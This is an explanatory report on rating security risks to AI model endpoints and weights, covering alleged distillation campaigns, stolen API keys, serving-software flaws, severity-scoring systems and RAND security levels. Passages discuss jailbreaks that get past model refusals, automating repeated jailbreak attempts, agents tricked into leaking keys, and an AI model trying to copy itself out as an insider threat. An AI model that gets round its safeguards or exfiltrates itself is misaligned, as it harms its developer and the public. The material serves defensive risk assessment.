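Almost all of these figures come from the companies that say they were attacked. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation undermines them. In February it said it had traced each campaign to a specific company through internet addresses, details of the requests and signs of the infrastructure behind them, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors. It also said some request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is a plausible basis for attribution, but Anthropic hasn't published the records others would need to check it.

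OpenAI published less. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how often the extraction worked, which models it targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their work confirms the weaknesses existed but can't show who used them.

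Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover different periods and could both be right. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. In its September report, Anthropic counted 151 million from May to July. Both figures can be right if at least 122 million exchanges came in the 56 days after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported.

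The US government has supported the accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Parts of the advisory are hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5's release that August. Later versions of V3 may explain the entry. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without using OpenAI's endpoint.

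Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry called the US accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that US companies have recast as theft. This is an objection more to the word "theft" than to the facts, and it doesn't explain the fake accounts.

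The largest unknown is how much the distillers gained. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies by company and skill. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. If so, refusing dangerous questions isn't enough to keep a distilled model from acquiring these abilities. Anthropic's report gives no figures for either finding.

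### Whether RAND's experts were wrong about distillation

In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that even OC5 attackers had only about a 50% chance of succeeding at distillation. Anthropic says several companies were doing it at the same time in 2026.

The cost of collecting the answers doesn't explain the low scores. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of output and the developer charged $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have cost $1,500, MiniMax's 13 million $130,000, and Alibaba's 151 million about $1.5 million. Those sums fit the budgets of OC2, OC3 and OC4 respectively. Real exchanges on long programming tasks may cost far more, while stolen payment cards and keys would reduce the bill.

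The experts' scores look much too low if success means collecting many useful answers, but the 2026 evidence doesn't contradict them if it means producing a model about as good as the original. Open models still trailed the best closed ones. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Yet K3 did far worse than the best closed models in the tests on browser flaws.

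K3's result isn't a clean test of distillation, because Fable 5 has strong safeguards on cyber tasks and may have refused to give the answers K3 would have needed. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills for this reason and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Open models might also be much further behind without distillation, but nobody outside the companies can compare K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers.

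RAND's scale also fits distillers poorly. The OC1 to OC5 budgets cover an attack, but a distiller's success depends more on the chips and engineers it already has for its ordinary business. A syndicate with $1 million and no training hardware could collect as many answers as MiniMax but do much less with them. The experts also warned that nobody could be confident about the scores for attacks specific to AI.

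The best explanation is that the experts were mostly rating a different outcome. An assessor should therefore split distillation into two entries. RAND's scores are still a reasonable starting point for reproducing most of a leading model's ability, but an established AI company probably deserves a 4 or 5 for improving a competing model. The second outcome is less harmful, but the harm isn't negligible. If distillation cut a rival's lag from eight months to six, the invented developer would lose a quarter of the time it has the best model to itself.

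The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less valuable. This is easier than proving who is behind an account, but mistakes hurt paying customers. If the hypothetical developer wrongly flagged 0.1% of its million users, 1,000 would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic instead summarises Claude's reasoning for everyone, blocks requests when it is confident they belong to a campaign, and asks some users to prove their identity.

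### Flaws in the software that serves the model

Serving software, also called inference software, loads the weights into memory, groups incoming requests and returns the results. It has to process text from strangers on a machine that holds the unencrypted weights. A flaw that lets a request run code may give an ordinary user administrator access in one step.

The attacker who broke into NEAR AI's server in November 2026 used such a flaw. The breach was small, but it would have done more harm if NEAR AI had been running valuable private weights.

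The effect on a theft rating can be large. In the earlier example, an ordinary outsider had to get into the network (10%), gain a reader's rights (20%) and get the file out (50%). If a flaw in the serving software puts the outsider directly where the weights are, the middle step disappears:

0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

That is five times the original 1%. With the upload limits and output checks that cut the chance of the last step to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.5%. A developer can limit how much the server can send out after someone exploits a flaw, even though it can't prevent every flaw in code that outsiders write.

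An attacker's ability to exploit a flaw in serving software depends mainly on whether a patch exists. An OC1 attacker has a fair chance of exploiting a known flaw that the target has not patched, but little chance of finding a new one. The invented developer's rating can therefore change as soon as somebody publishes a fix, because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Many companies run the same few serving programs, so an attacker with one working method can try it on all of them. The flaw's severity score is the same at each company, but the risk is higher where the server holds secret weights or sensitive requests.

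### Stolen keys and their bills

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to show who should pay. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the customer's expense, without attacking the provider's servers.

Criminals find keys in places the provider does not control. Anthropic describes one French-speaking operator who used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. That is about an OC2 operation. Anthropic links the operator to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. During break-ins by the group's members, attackers stole one target company's AI keys from its software vendors. One attacker then used a key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

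The charges from a stolen key grow each day the theft goes unnoticed. In the worst cases reported by Google and Mandiant, they exceeded $100,000 in a day. At $100,000 a day, three weeks would cost $2.1 million, although a thief who wants to stay hidden would spend less. A daily spending limit of $1,000 would cap the loss over the same three weeks at $21,000. Setting a limit costs little, and it caps the loss even if the customer never finds out how the key leaked.

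A spending limit doesn't limit harm to third parties in the same way. The attack on the retailer may have required little use of the model. The thief also acts under an innocent company's name, which makes the traffic look more trustworthy and misleads investigators. Anthropic says the resellers that supply distillers use stolen keys too. An assessor should record the financial loss and the misuse as separate harms because they affect different people and require different defences.

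### Leaks between customers

A serving endpoint handles requests from many customers on the same machines, so a mistake can send one customer's data to another without any attacker being involved. The invented developer has a million users who each send ten requests a day. If its software misdirected one answer in a million, ten answers would reach the wrong person every day. The rating for such accidents should be based on how often the software fails, because there is no attacker whose capability could be rated.

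Attackers can also look for gaps in the separation between customers. OpenAI fixed one such gap in its response to the July campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning could have recovered its contents. That precondition matters for the rating, and OpenAI reported no direct access to stored conversations. The harm could still have been serious, since a model's reasoning about a confidential document may repeat parts of it.

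A larger exposure in 2026 allegedly came from two providers, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says they forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. The requests reportedly included working login details for a Russian government database and internal code from large Chinese companies. Those customers had no way of knowing that a US company was receiving their data. If Anthropic's account is right, a customer's threat model has to include the provider and the provider's suppliers.

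Any shared service concentrates this risk. In another case from the same report, criminals broke into one software company and stole data from about 200 of its customers. An endpoint with a similar design could expose as many organisations in one breach, so its harm rating should reflect the number of customers on the shared system.

### Denial of service

An attacker who floods an endpoint is trying to stop the service, which doesn't require breaking into any system. Language models are easier to overload than ordinary websites because some requests take far more computing than others. The invented developer receives 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second. If each of an attacker's requests took 100 times as much computing as a normal one, about 1.2 of them a second would double the load.

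Distillation can unintentionally strain a service. Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would add about 30% to the hypothetical developer's traffic, or more if the tasks were longer than usual.

Flooding the endpoint with requests takes little capability and usually does little harm, because service returns when the flood stops and nothing has been stolen. The rating should be higher if customers rely on the model for urgent work such as hospital triage. Limits on the length and number of requests reduce the attacker's advantage, but they work less well when the attacker spreads requests over thousands of accounts, as the distillers did.

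### Why misuse through an ordinary account needs its own rating

Someone can use a commercial model to plan a crime without attacking the endpoint, by signing up, paying and asking for help. This requires only the lowest level of access, so the likelihood of misuse depends mostly on how many people want to do harm and how well the provider's safeguards work.

These users vary widely in capability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that looked less obviously foreign. At the more capable end, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking espionage group using Claude throughout an operation aimed at more than 20 organisations. The group's links to a state suggest OC4, but it needed no more access to Claude than the scammers had to ChatGPT.

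Like the use of stolen access, this needs a separate rating from theft of the weights, because it is easier to attempt and the provider can monitor and end it. The harm from one user is roughly:

harm = (harm per day × days until the ban) + harm from what the user keeps

If faster detection cuts the time to a ban from three weeks to one day, the first part shrinks by about 95%, but the second part stays the same.

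According to unwire.hk, Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic judged that the consultant had links to Mali's state security service. The finished platform ran on a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

Monitoring also has to distinguish harmful users from legitimate ones. The same report covers five cases of possible help with biological weapons. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't conclude that they meant any harm. A provider will lose honest researchers if it bans every such user, but it may act too late if it waits for proof of intent. For biology, the assessor should not assume that the provider will revoke access quickly, even if it usually does so for fraud.

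Safeguards can also move misuse to other models, as they did when Z.AI's staff left Fable for weaker ones. This lowers the public's risk less than the developer's, so an assessor working for a government should rate the counterfactual harm, meaning the harm beyond what the same people could do with other models.

The provider's records still give it much better evidence about these attacks than is available about theft. It can count the accounts it banned, check how long each had been active and what each was used for, and revise the rating accordingly. The published cases are less useful for this because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical.

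## Severity scores for single vulnerabilities

A developer that runs an endpoint regularly receives reports of flaws in its software and has to decide which to fix first. Many reports include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023.

### What CVSS 4.0 records

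FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sorts its metrics into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, and the software's vendor usually sets them. The threat metric describes how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. Environmental metrics describe the setting where the software runs, so the organisation running it has to supply them. The fourth group adds context, such as how hard it would be to recover, but doesn't affect the score.

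Suppose the invented developer's inference server has a flaw much like the one behind the NEAR AI breach. The flaw lets anyone who can send the server a request run code of their choice on it without logging in. The table gives the flaw's base metrics.

| Base metric | What it records | Value for this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network (N) |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must defeat built-in protections | Low (L) |
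| Attack requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | None (N) |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None (N) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None (N) |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on the server | High (H) for all three |
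| Impact on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | The same losses on other systems | None (N) for all three |

Analysts write these values as a string called a vector. The first part gives the version and the conditions for an attack:

CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N

The second part, which follows on the same line after a slash, gives the impacts:

VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

The score is 9.3, which is critical. CVSS calls scores from 9.0 critical, from 7.0 high and from 4.0 medium.

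Requiring a free account would probably not lower the score, because an account that attackers can create themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege. If the developer had to approve each account, the privilege metric would rise to Low and the score would fall to 8.7.

A CVSS v4.0 score comes from a lookup table. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), about 15 million possible vectors fall into 270 groups, which experts compared and ranked. Six sets of metrics determine a vector's group. Under CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, a flaw reaches the highest level in the first set only if an attacker can exploit it over a network with no privileges and no help from a user. The invented flaw meets all three conditions. A final adjustment lowers the score slightly if the vector is less severe than the worst one in its group.

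The threat metric has three values: Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. If nobody sets it, the calculation uses Attacked. Changing it to Unreported lowers the invented flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.1. This is often a fair correction, since only 3–5% of published flaws have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. But Unreported means only that the assessor knows of no exploit, and states keep theirs secret. An assessor defending weights against OC4 or OC5 operations should leave the metric at Attacked.

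### The same flaw on two servers

The invented developer runs the flawed software on two servers. One runs a public demo of a small model that anyone can download, and holds no customer data. The other holds unreleased frontier weights that staff are testing. The base score is 9.3 for both because it describes the software, assuming a reasonable worst case across everywhere people might install it.

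The developer can use two kinds of environmental metric to tell the servers apart. Security requirements record how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would matter. Modified base metrics record local conditions, such as a firewall that keeps outsiders from reaching the server.

| Server | Environmental metrics | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | All three security requirements Low | 8.9 |
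| Frontier weights | All three security requirements High | 9.3 |
| Frontier weights, behind a firewall | As above, with attack vector changed to Adjacent | 8.7 |
| Frontier weights, behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system | As above, with attack complexity changed to High | 7.7 |

The 8.9 comes from working through FIRST's scoring table. The firewall and intrusion prevention scores are from FIRST's guide, which uses the same vector.

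Security requirements default to High, so changing them can lower a score but never raise it. The scores for a free model and for perhaps the most valuable file the company owns therefore differ by only 0.4 points. Defences have a much larger effect. In FIRST's guide, the same flaw's score falls to 1.0 when access is also restricted to administrators, the attack requires a user's help, and all three impacts are reduced to Low.

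Some defences don't change the score. When the guide adds the condition that the server is only available some of the time, the score stays at 7.7. This condition changes attack requirements, which belong to the same set as attack complexity, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved that set to its lower level.

The fully defended frontier server scores 7.7 and the demonstration server 8.9, so a team that fixes the highest scores first would start with the demonstration server. The three-factor rating reverses that order. In NIST's sample table, the risk to the frontier server is high if an attack is moderately likely and would do very high harm. The risk to the demonstration server is low even if an attack is very likely, because the harm would be low.

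CVSS also leaves out much of the harm that makes frontier weights worth guarding. A High security requirement means a loss would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or for people associated with it, such as employees and customers. FIRST excludes threats to life and property from the score, except that an assessor can record a Safety impact if exploiting the flaw would predictably injure someone through a loss of integrity or availability. Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, so the score does not account for a weapon that someone later builds with the stolen model.

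Many organisations don't make these adjustments. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Christopher Turner, who works on NIST's vulnerability database, says that relying only on the base metrics is "simply incorrect". For AI models, even the full score is a poor measure of harm, so the assessor should use CVSS to judge how easily someone could exploit the flaw, and should rate the harm separately.

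### How AIVSS adjusts the score for AI agents

OWASP's draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it if the flaw affects an AI agent. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. That version was still current in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion (2026).

OWASP calculates the score in two steps:

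uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the flawed server also runs the hypothetical developer's agent, which reads public bug reports and edits the training code.

| Factor | Scores 1 if the agent | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 1 |
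| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Plans and acts directly on natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions as it runs | 0 |
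| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists and 0.50 if nobody knows of one. OWASP's default is 0.97, on the grounds that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration against an agent into a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. With the default threat multiplier and no mitigation:

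uplift = (10 − 9.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 0.44

AIVSS = 9.3 + 0.44 ≈ 9.7

One of OWASP's own examples, a malicious open-source library that takes over an agent's computer, has the same CVSS vector, factor total (6.5) and final score (9.7) as the invented case above, but its individual factor ratings are quite different. OWASP rates language 0 in its example because the attack doesn't use it, while the table above rates it 1 because language drives everything the invented agent does. The scoring guide describes properties of the agent, but the worked examples often rate how much each property contributes to the attack. Two careful assessors could therefore produce different totals for the same case.

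### Whether the agent factors measure anything

The ten factors describe real differences between agents. An agent that acts without approval can do more damage than one that waits for a person to agree. Whether the AIVSS score reflects those differences is easier to judge after rearranging the formula. Without mitigation, it is:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10, where k = (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

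The result is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, and the agent factors determine how close it is to 10. The table shows the effect on the invented flaw and on one with a base score of 2.1, using the default threat multiplier.

| Factor total | Flaw with CVSS 9.3 | Flaw with CVSS 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| 5.5 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| 6.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

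The factors hardly affect the severe flaw's score. Removing all of the hypothetical agent's tools would cut its factor total from 6.5 to 5.5, but the flaw would still score 9.7. The flaw stays in the critical band at any factor total from 0 to 10, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent.

For the minor flaw, the factors matter more than the flaw itself. A factor total of 6.5 makes it high and 6.0 makes it medium, so a half-point disagreement about one factor can change the band. All ten factors also have the same weight, so an agent with powerful tools and complete logs gets the same total as one with no tools and no logs if their other ratings match, although the first could do far more damage.

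The tools factor can also count the same danger twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system a compromised agent could reach through its tools when they rate the impact on subsequent systems. If the invented agent could give an attacker full control of the training machines, all three subsequent-system impacts would become High and the CVSS score would rise from 9.3 to 10.0. AIVSS could not raise it further, because 10.0 is the maximum. For a flaw with a lower base score, the agent's tools would raise both the CVSS score and the AIVSS uplift.

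The mitigation factor has the opposite problem because it can push a score below the CVSS base score, which OWASP describes as a floor. With strong defences, the invented flaw's 9.7 is multiplied by 0.67, which gives 6.5, well below its base score. The factor can never cut a score by more than a third, however much access the defences remove. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report results.

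OWASP also warns users not to average its scores because they are ordinal, which means they rank flaws without measuring the distances between them. But the formula averages a CVSS score with 10, which makes sense only if those distances are meaningful.

The total therefore mostly just raises the severity score. The separate ratings are more useful as a checklist, because each one identifies something the developer could change. OWASP's advice for a large uplift is sensible for the same reason. It recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the original flaw will do little to lower the score.

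### How far scorers agree

Severity scores are useful for comparing flaws only if different people score the same flaw similarly. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated particular metrics inconsistently, even for some of the most common types of flaw. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. The study used an earlier version of CVSS, so the figures may not apply to version 4.0, which changed several metrics.

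The formula doesn't seem to be the main cause. Mell, Spring and colleagues, in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, compared the CVSS 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain the system. The formula's scores differed from the experts' views by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. That supports the formula as a summary of expert opinion, but each score still depends on people choosing the right input values.

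Even specialists can misread a metric. In an OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP sets user interaction to Active because the attacker has to take part in the dialogue. But FIRST defines the metric as covering only people other than the attacker. Under that definition, it should be None, and the base score should be higher than OWASP's 2.1. The error is easy to make with a language model because the attacker is often also the user.

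The invented developer can best guard against such errors by recording the full vector and explaining each value in a sentence. A second assessor can then challenge one choice instead of arguing about whether a flaw feels like an 8 or a 9.

### What NIST's change means for AI software

NIST, a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which takes entries, called CVEs, from the public list of known flaws and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Until recently, NIST scored every flaw itself, even if whoever submitted it had already provided a score, which gave many organisations a second opinion.

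NIST (2026) changed this on 15 April 2026 because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said the backlog kept growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The database still lists every flaw, but NIST now adds details promptly only for those that meet its priority criteria. It gives the rest its lowest priority and sets no date for analysing them. It also no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitter has already scored. Backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 now have no date for analysis either, although users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw.

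The announcement doesn't mention AI software, so flaws in AI software get no special treatment. If attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw in an inference server, it should still get prompt attention, because NIST has always given priority to flaws in the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A newly reported flaw in a little-used package for running models may get no attention from NIST, in which case the only public score may come from the package's maintainers, or there may be no score.

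A developer that sorts flaws automatically could easily mistake a missing score for a low one. The hypothetical developer should treat any unscored flaw in software that can read its weights as critical until someone has assessed it. It should also keep its own list of the packages on the servers that run this software, because a scanner that relies on NIST's product lists might not match a new flaw to the software it affects.

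### SSVC and EPSS as aids to triage

Two other systems help organisations decide what to fix first. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the security centre CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the number with a decision tree. In the version for organisations that run software, the assessor works through four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- How exposed is the system?
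- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How badly would a successful attack affect people's safety and the organisation's mission?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from deferring the fix to making it immediately. SSVC suits the two servers better than CVSS does, because its last question can separate them more clearly than a 0.4-point difference in score. The assessor can also see which answer led to the decision. SSVC is less precise, however, so a team with 500 flaws in the same category still has to rank them.

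CERT/CC has also turned CVSS into a set of decision tables. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* produces a severity band instead of a number, which avoids arguments over tenths of a point. OWASP's AIVSS team is working on an SSVC approach for AI agents, and intends people to use it alongside the AIVSS score.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Most flaws never get a working exploit, so a company with 1,000 critical flaws can use EPSS to start with the few that attackers are likely to exploit soon.

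The forecast covers exploitation anywhere, so a flaw gets the same forecast on the demonstration server as on the server with the frontier weights. It also depends on evidence of past attacks. A state that secretly uses a flaw against one AI company leaves little data for training the model, and a flaw that only the attacker knows about has no published entry to score. EPSS is therefore most useful against OC1 to OC3 attackers who reuse known methods. A low forecast is a good reason to delay a fix on the demonstration server, but not on the server with the frontier weights.

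### When the software works as designed

All of these scoring systems were designed for software flaws. A language model can also cause harm when its software has no flaw, for example by giving a user instructions for a weapon after a jailbreak. The model has produced a likely continuation of the text, as it was built to do, and nobody has broken into a server.

CVSS handles this jailbreak badly. The user gains no forbidden access to data, changes no files and doesn't interrupt the service, so an analyst could set all six impacts to None. The score would then be 0.0, however dangerous the instructions are. Another analyst might reasonably argue that getting past a refusal damages the system's integrity. Setting that impact to Low, and leaving the other values as they are for the invented flaw, gives 6.9. The jailbreak is therefore rated either harmless or nearly high in severity, depending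 on how the analyst defines integrity.

Attacks on behavioural flaws also succeed only some of the time, which CVSS barely captures. A jailbreak might work in only 2% of attempts, but someone who automates 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

The same 2% has different consequences if the harmful answer appears by accident. A customer who asks one question has a 2% chance of seeing it, and a service with a million such customers would produce about 20,000 harmful answers. An assessor should therefore record both the success rate per attempt and the expected number of attempts.

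Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than software flaws. The maintainer of an inference server can correct the faulty code and publish a new version, but no single line of code makes a model give dangerous advice. The model's developer can retrain it or add a filter, and a slightly different request may still work afterward. A record that marks a jailbreak as fixed is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is gone than a similar record for a software flaw.

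Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws have tended to separate security flaws from jailbreaks and harmful text. Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, offering up to $20,000 for the most serious reports, such as attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account. The programme excluded jailbreaks and harmful text, which Google asked people to report through the product itself. Anthropic announced a programme in May 2025 that paid up to $25,000 for jailbreaks, but only for universal ones, which get past the safeguards on a wide range of questions. It was mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

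Google's and Anthropic's approaches are similar in that both base payment on what an attacker gains, not on how surprising the model's answer is. Google treats a behavioural flaw as a security problem if it leads to an action or a leak, and Anthropic does so if it reliably gives access to knowledge that could contribute to mass casualties. Rewards are only a rough guide to severity because they also reflect how much a company wants outsiders to look for a particular problem.

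The assessor should score a jailbreak of the invented developer's model with the capability-based harm rating instead of CVSS, and adjust the rating for how often the jailbreak works and how widely it applies. If the jailbreak makes an agent misuse its tools, the assessor should base the rating on what those tools can reach. The same weakness in a model may let one prompt get a chatbot to insult its user and another get an agent to send out its administrator's key, but only the second gives an attacker a way into the company.

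## From ratings to a required level of security

A developer can fix every high-scoring flaw in its software and still have too little security for its model. For example, no patch will stop someone from bribing one of the invented developer's 50 readers. To decide how much security a model needs overall, developers and policymakers often use RAND's five security levels.

### The five security levels

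Each security level corresponds to the attacker category with the same number on RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority state operations (OC5). Each level also includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
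| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
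| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material | 8 |

RAND's definitions are worded more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

More capable attackers require more layers of defense because they get through each one more often. An attacker with an 80% chance of getting through each layer gets through two layers 64% of the time, but eight only 17% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that breaking one layer doesn't help with the next.

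RAND assigned each defence to a level using its feasibility scores for the attack the defence counters. The defence starts at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1, which means a better than 20% chance of success. Amateurs scored 3 for social engineering, so staff training starts at SL1. Bribery scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so insider threat programmes start at SL3. OC4 attackers are the first to score above 1 for placing a job candidate inside the target, and SL4 adds integrity tests for employees.

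RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts because defences affect each other and some need a backup, so the lists don't always follow the rule. For example, amateurs scored only 1 for compromising outside code, yet SL1 already includes a check that software is reputable before it is built into a product.

### What SL3 requires

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls for meeting the third level, adapted from NIST's general catalogue. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

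RAND's 2024 list for the same level shows roughly what would change at the invented developer. The 50 people with read access to the file would lose direct access and work through an interface that resists copying. Sensitive operations would need approval from more than one person. The developer would plant decoys to catch intruders, check its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and hire an elite outside team to attack it, including with an insider's access.

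When RAND (2024) published that list, it named several urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access and starting an insider threat programme. It considered all of them feasible within a year, but none was widely used at the time. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a later Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the leading US developers are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this. If the report is right, these companies may have some protection against criminals and insiders, but should not expect to stop a state that targets their weights.

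### What SL5 requires

The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, SL5, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

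The standard requires all work on the protected models to take place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights are kept in even more isolated "weight enclaves". Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails, so larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. The rooms have no windows, and their walls block electromagnetic signals. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

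Under these rules, training one model across several distant sites may become infeasible, because the sites need to exchange far more data than the limit allows. The network supports training and internal use, but not a public endpoint. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research and would earn more by using its best model for internal research than by serving it to customers.

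RAND's 2024 levels address only theft, while the draft also aims to prevent sabotage. It requires developers to screen all outside data for poisoning, although it acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft counts an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat, but it has no measures specific to such a model.

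The only dollar estimate for SL5 is a rough one from Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that developers could build now with proven technologies, but only for running finished models. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency work, so the invented developer could not simply move its million customers into one. Nobody can know how well the design resists a state until someone builds a prototype and attacks it.

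### The rule that links capability to security

Developers connect security to their models with an if-then rule:

if a model reaches capability threshold C, its security must reach standard S

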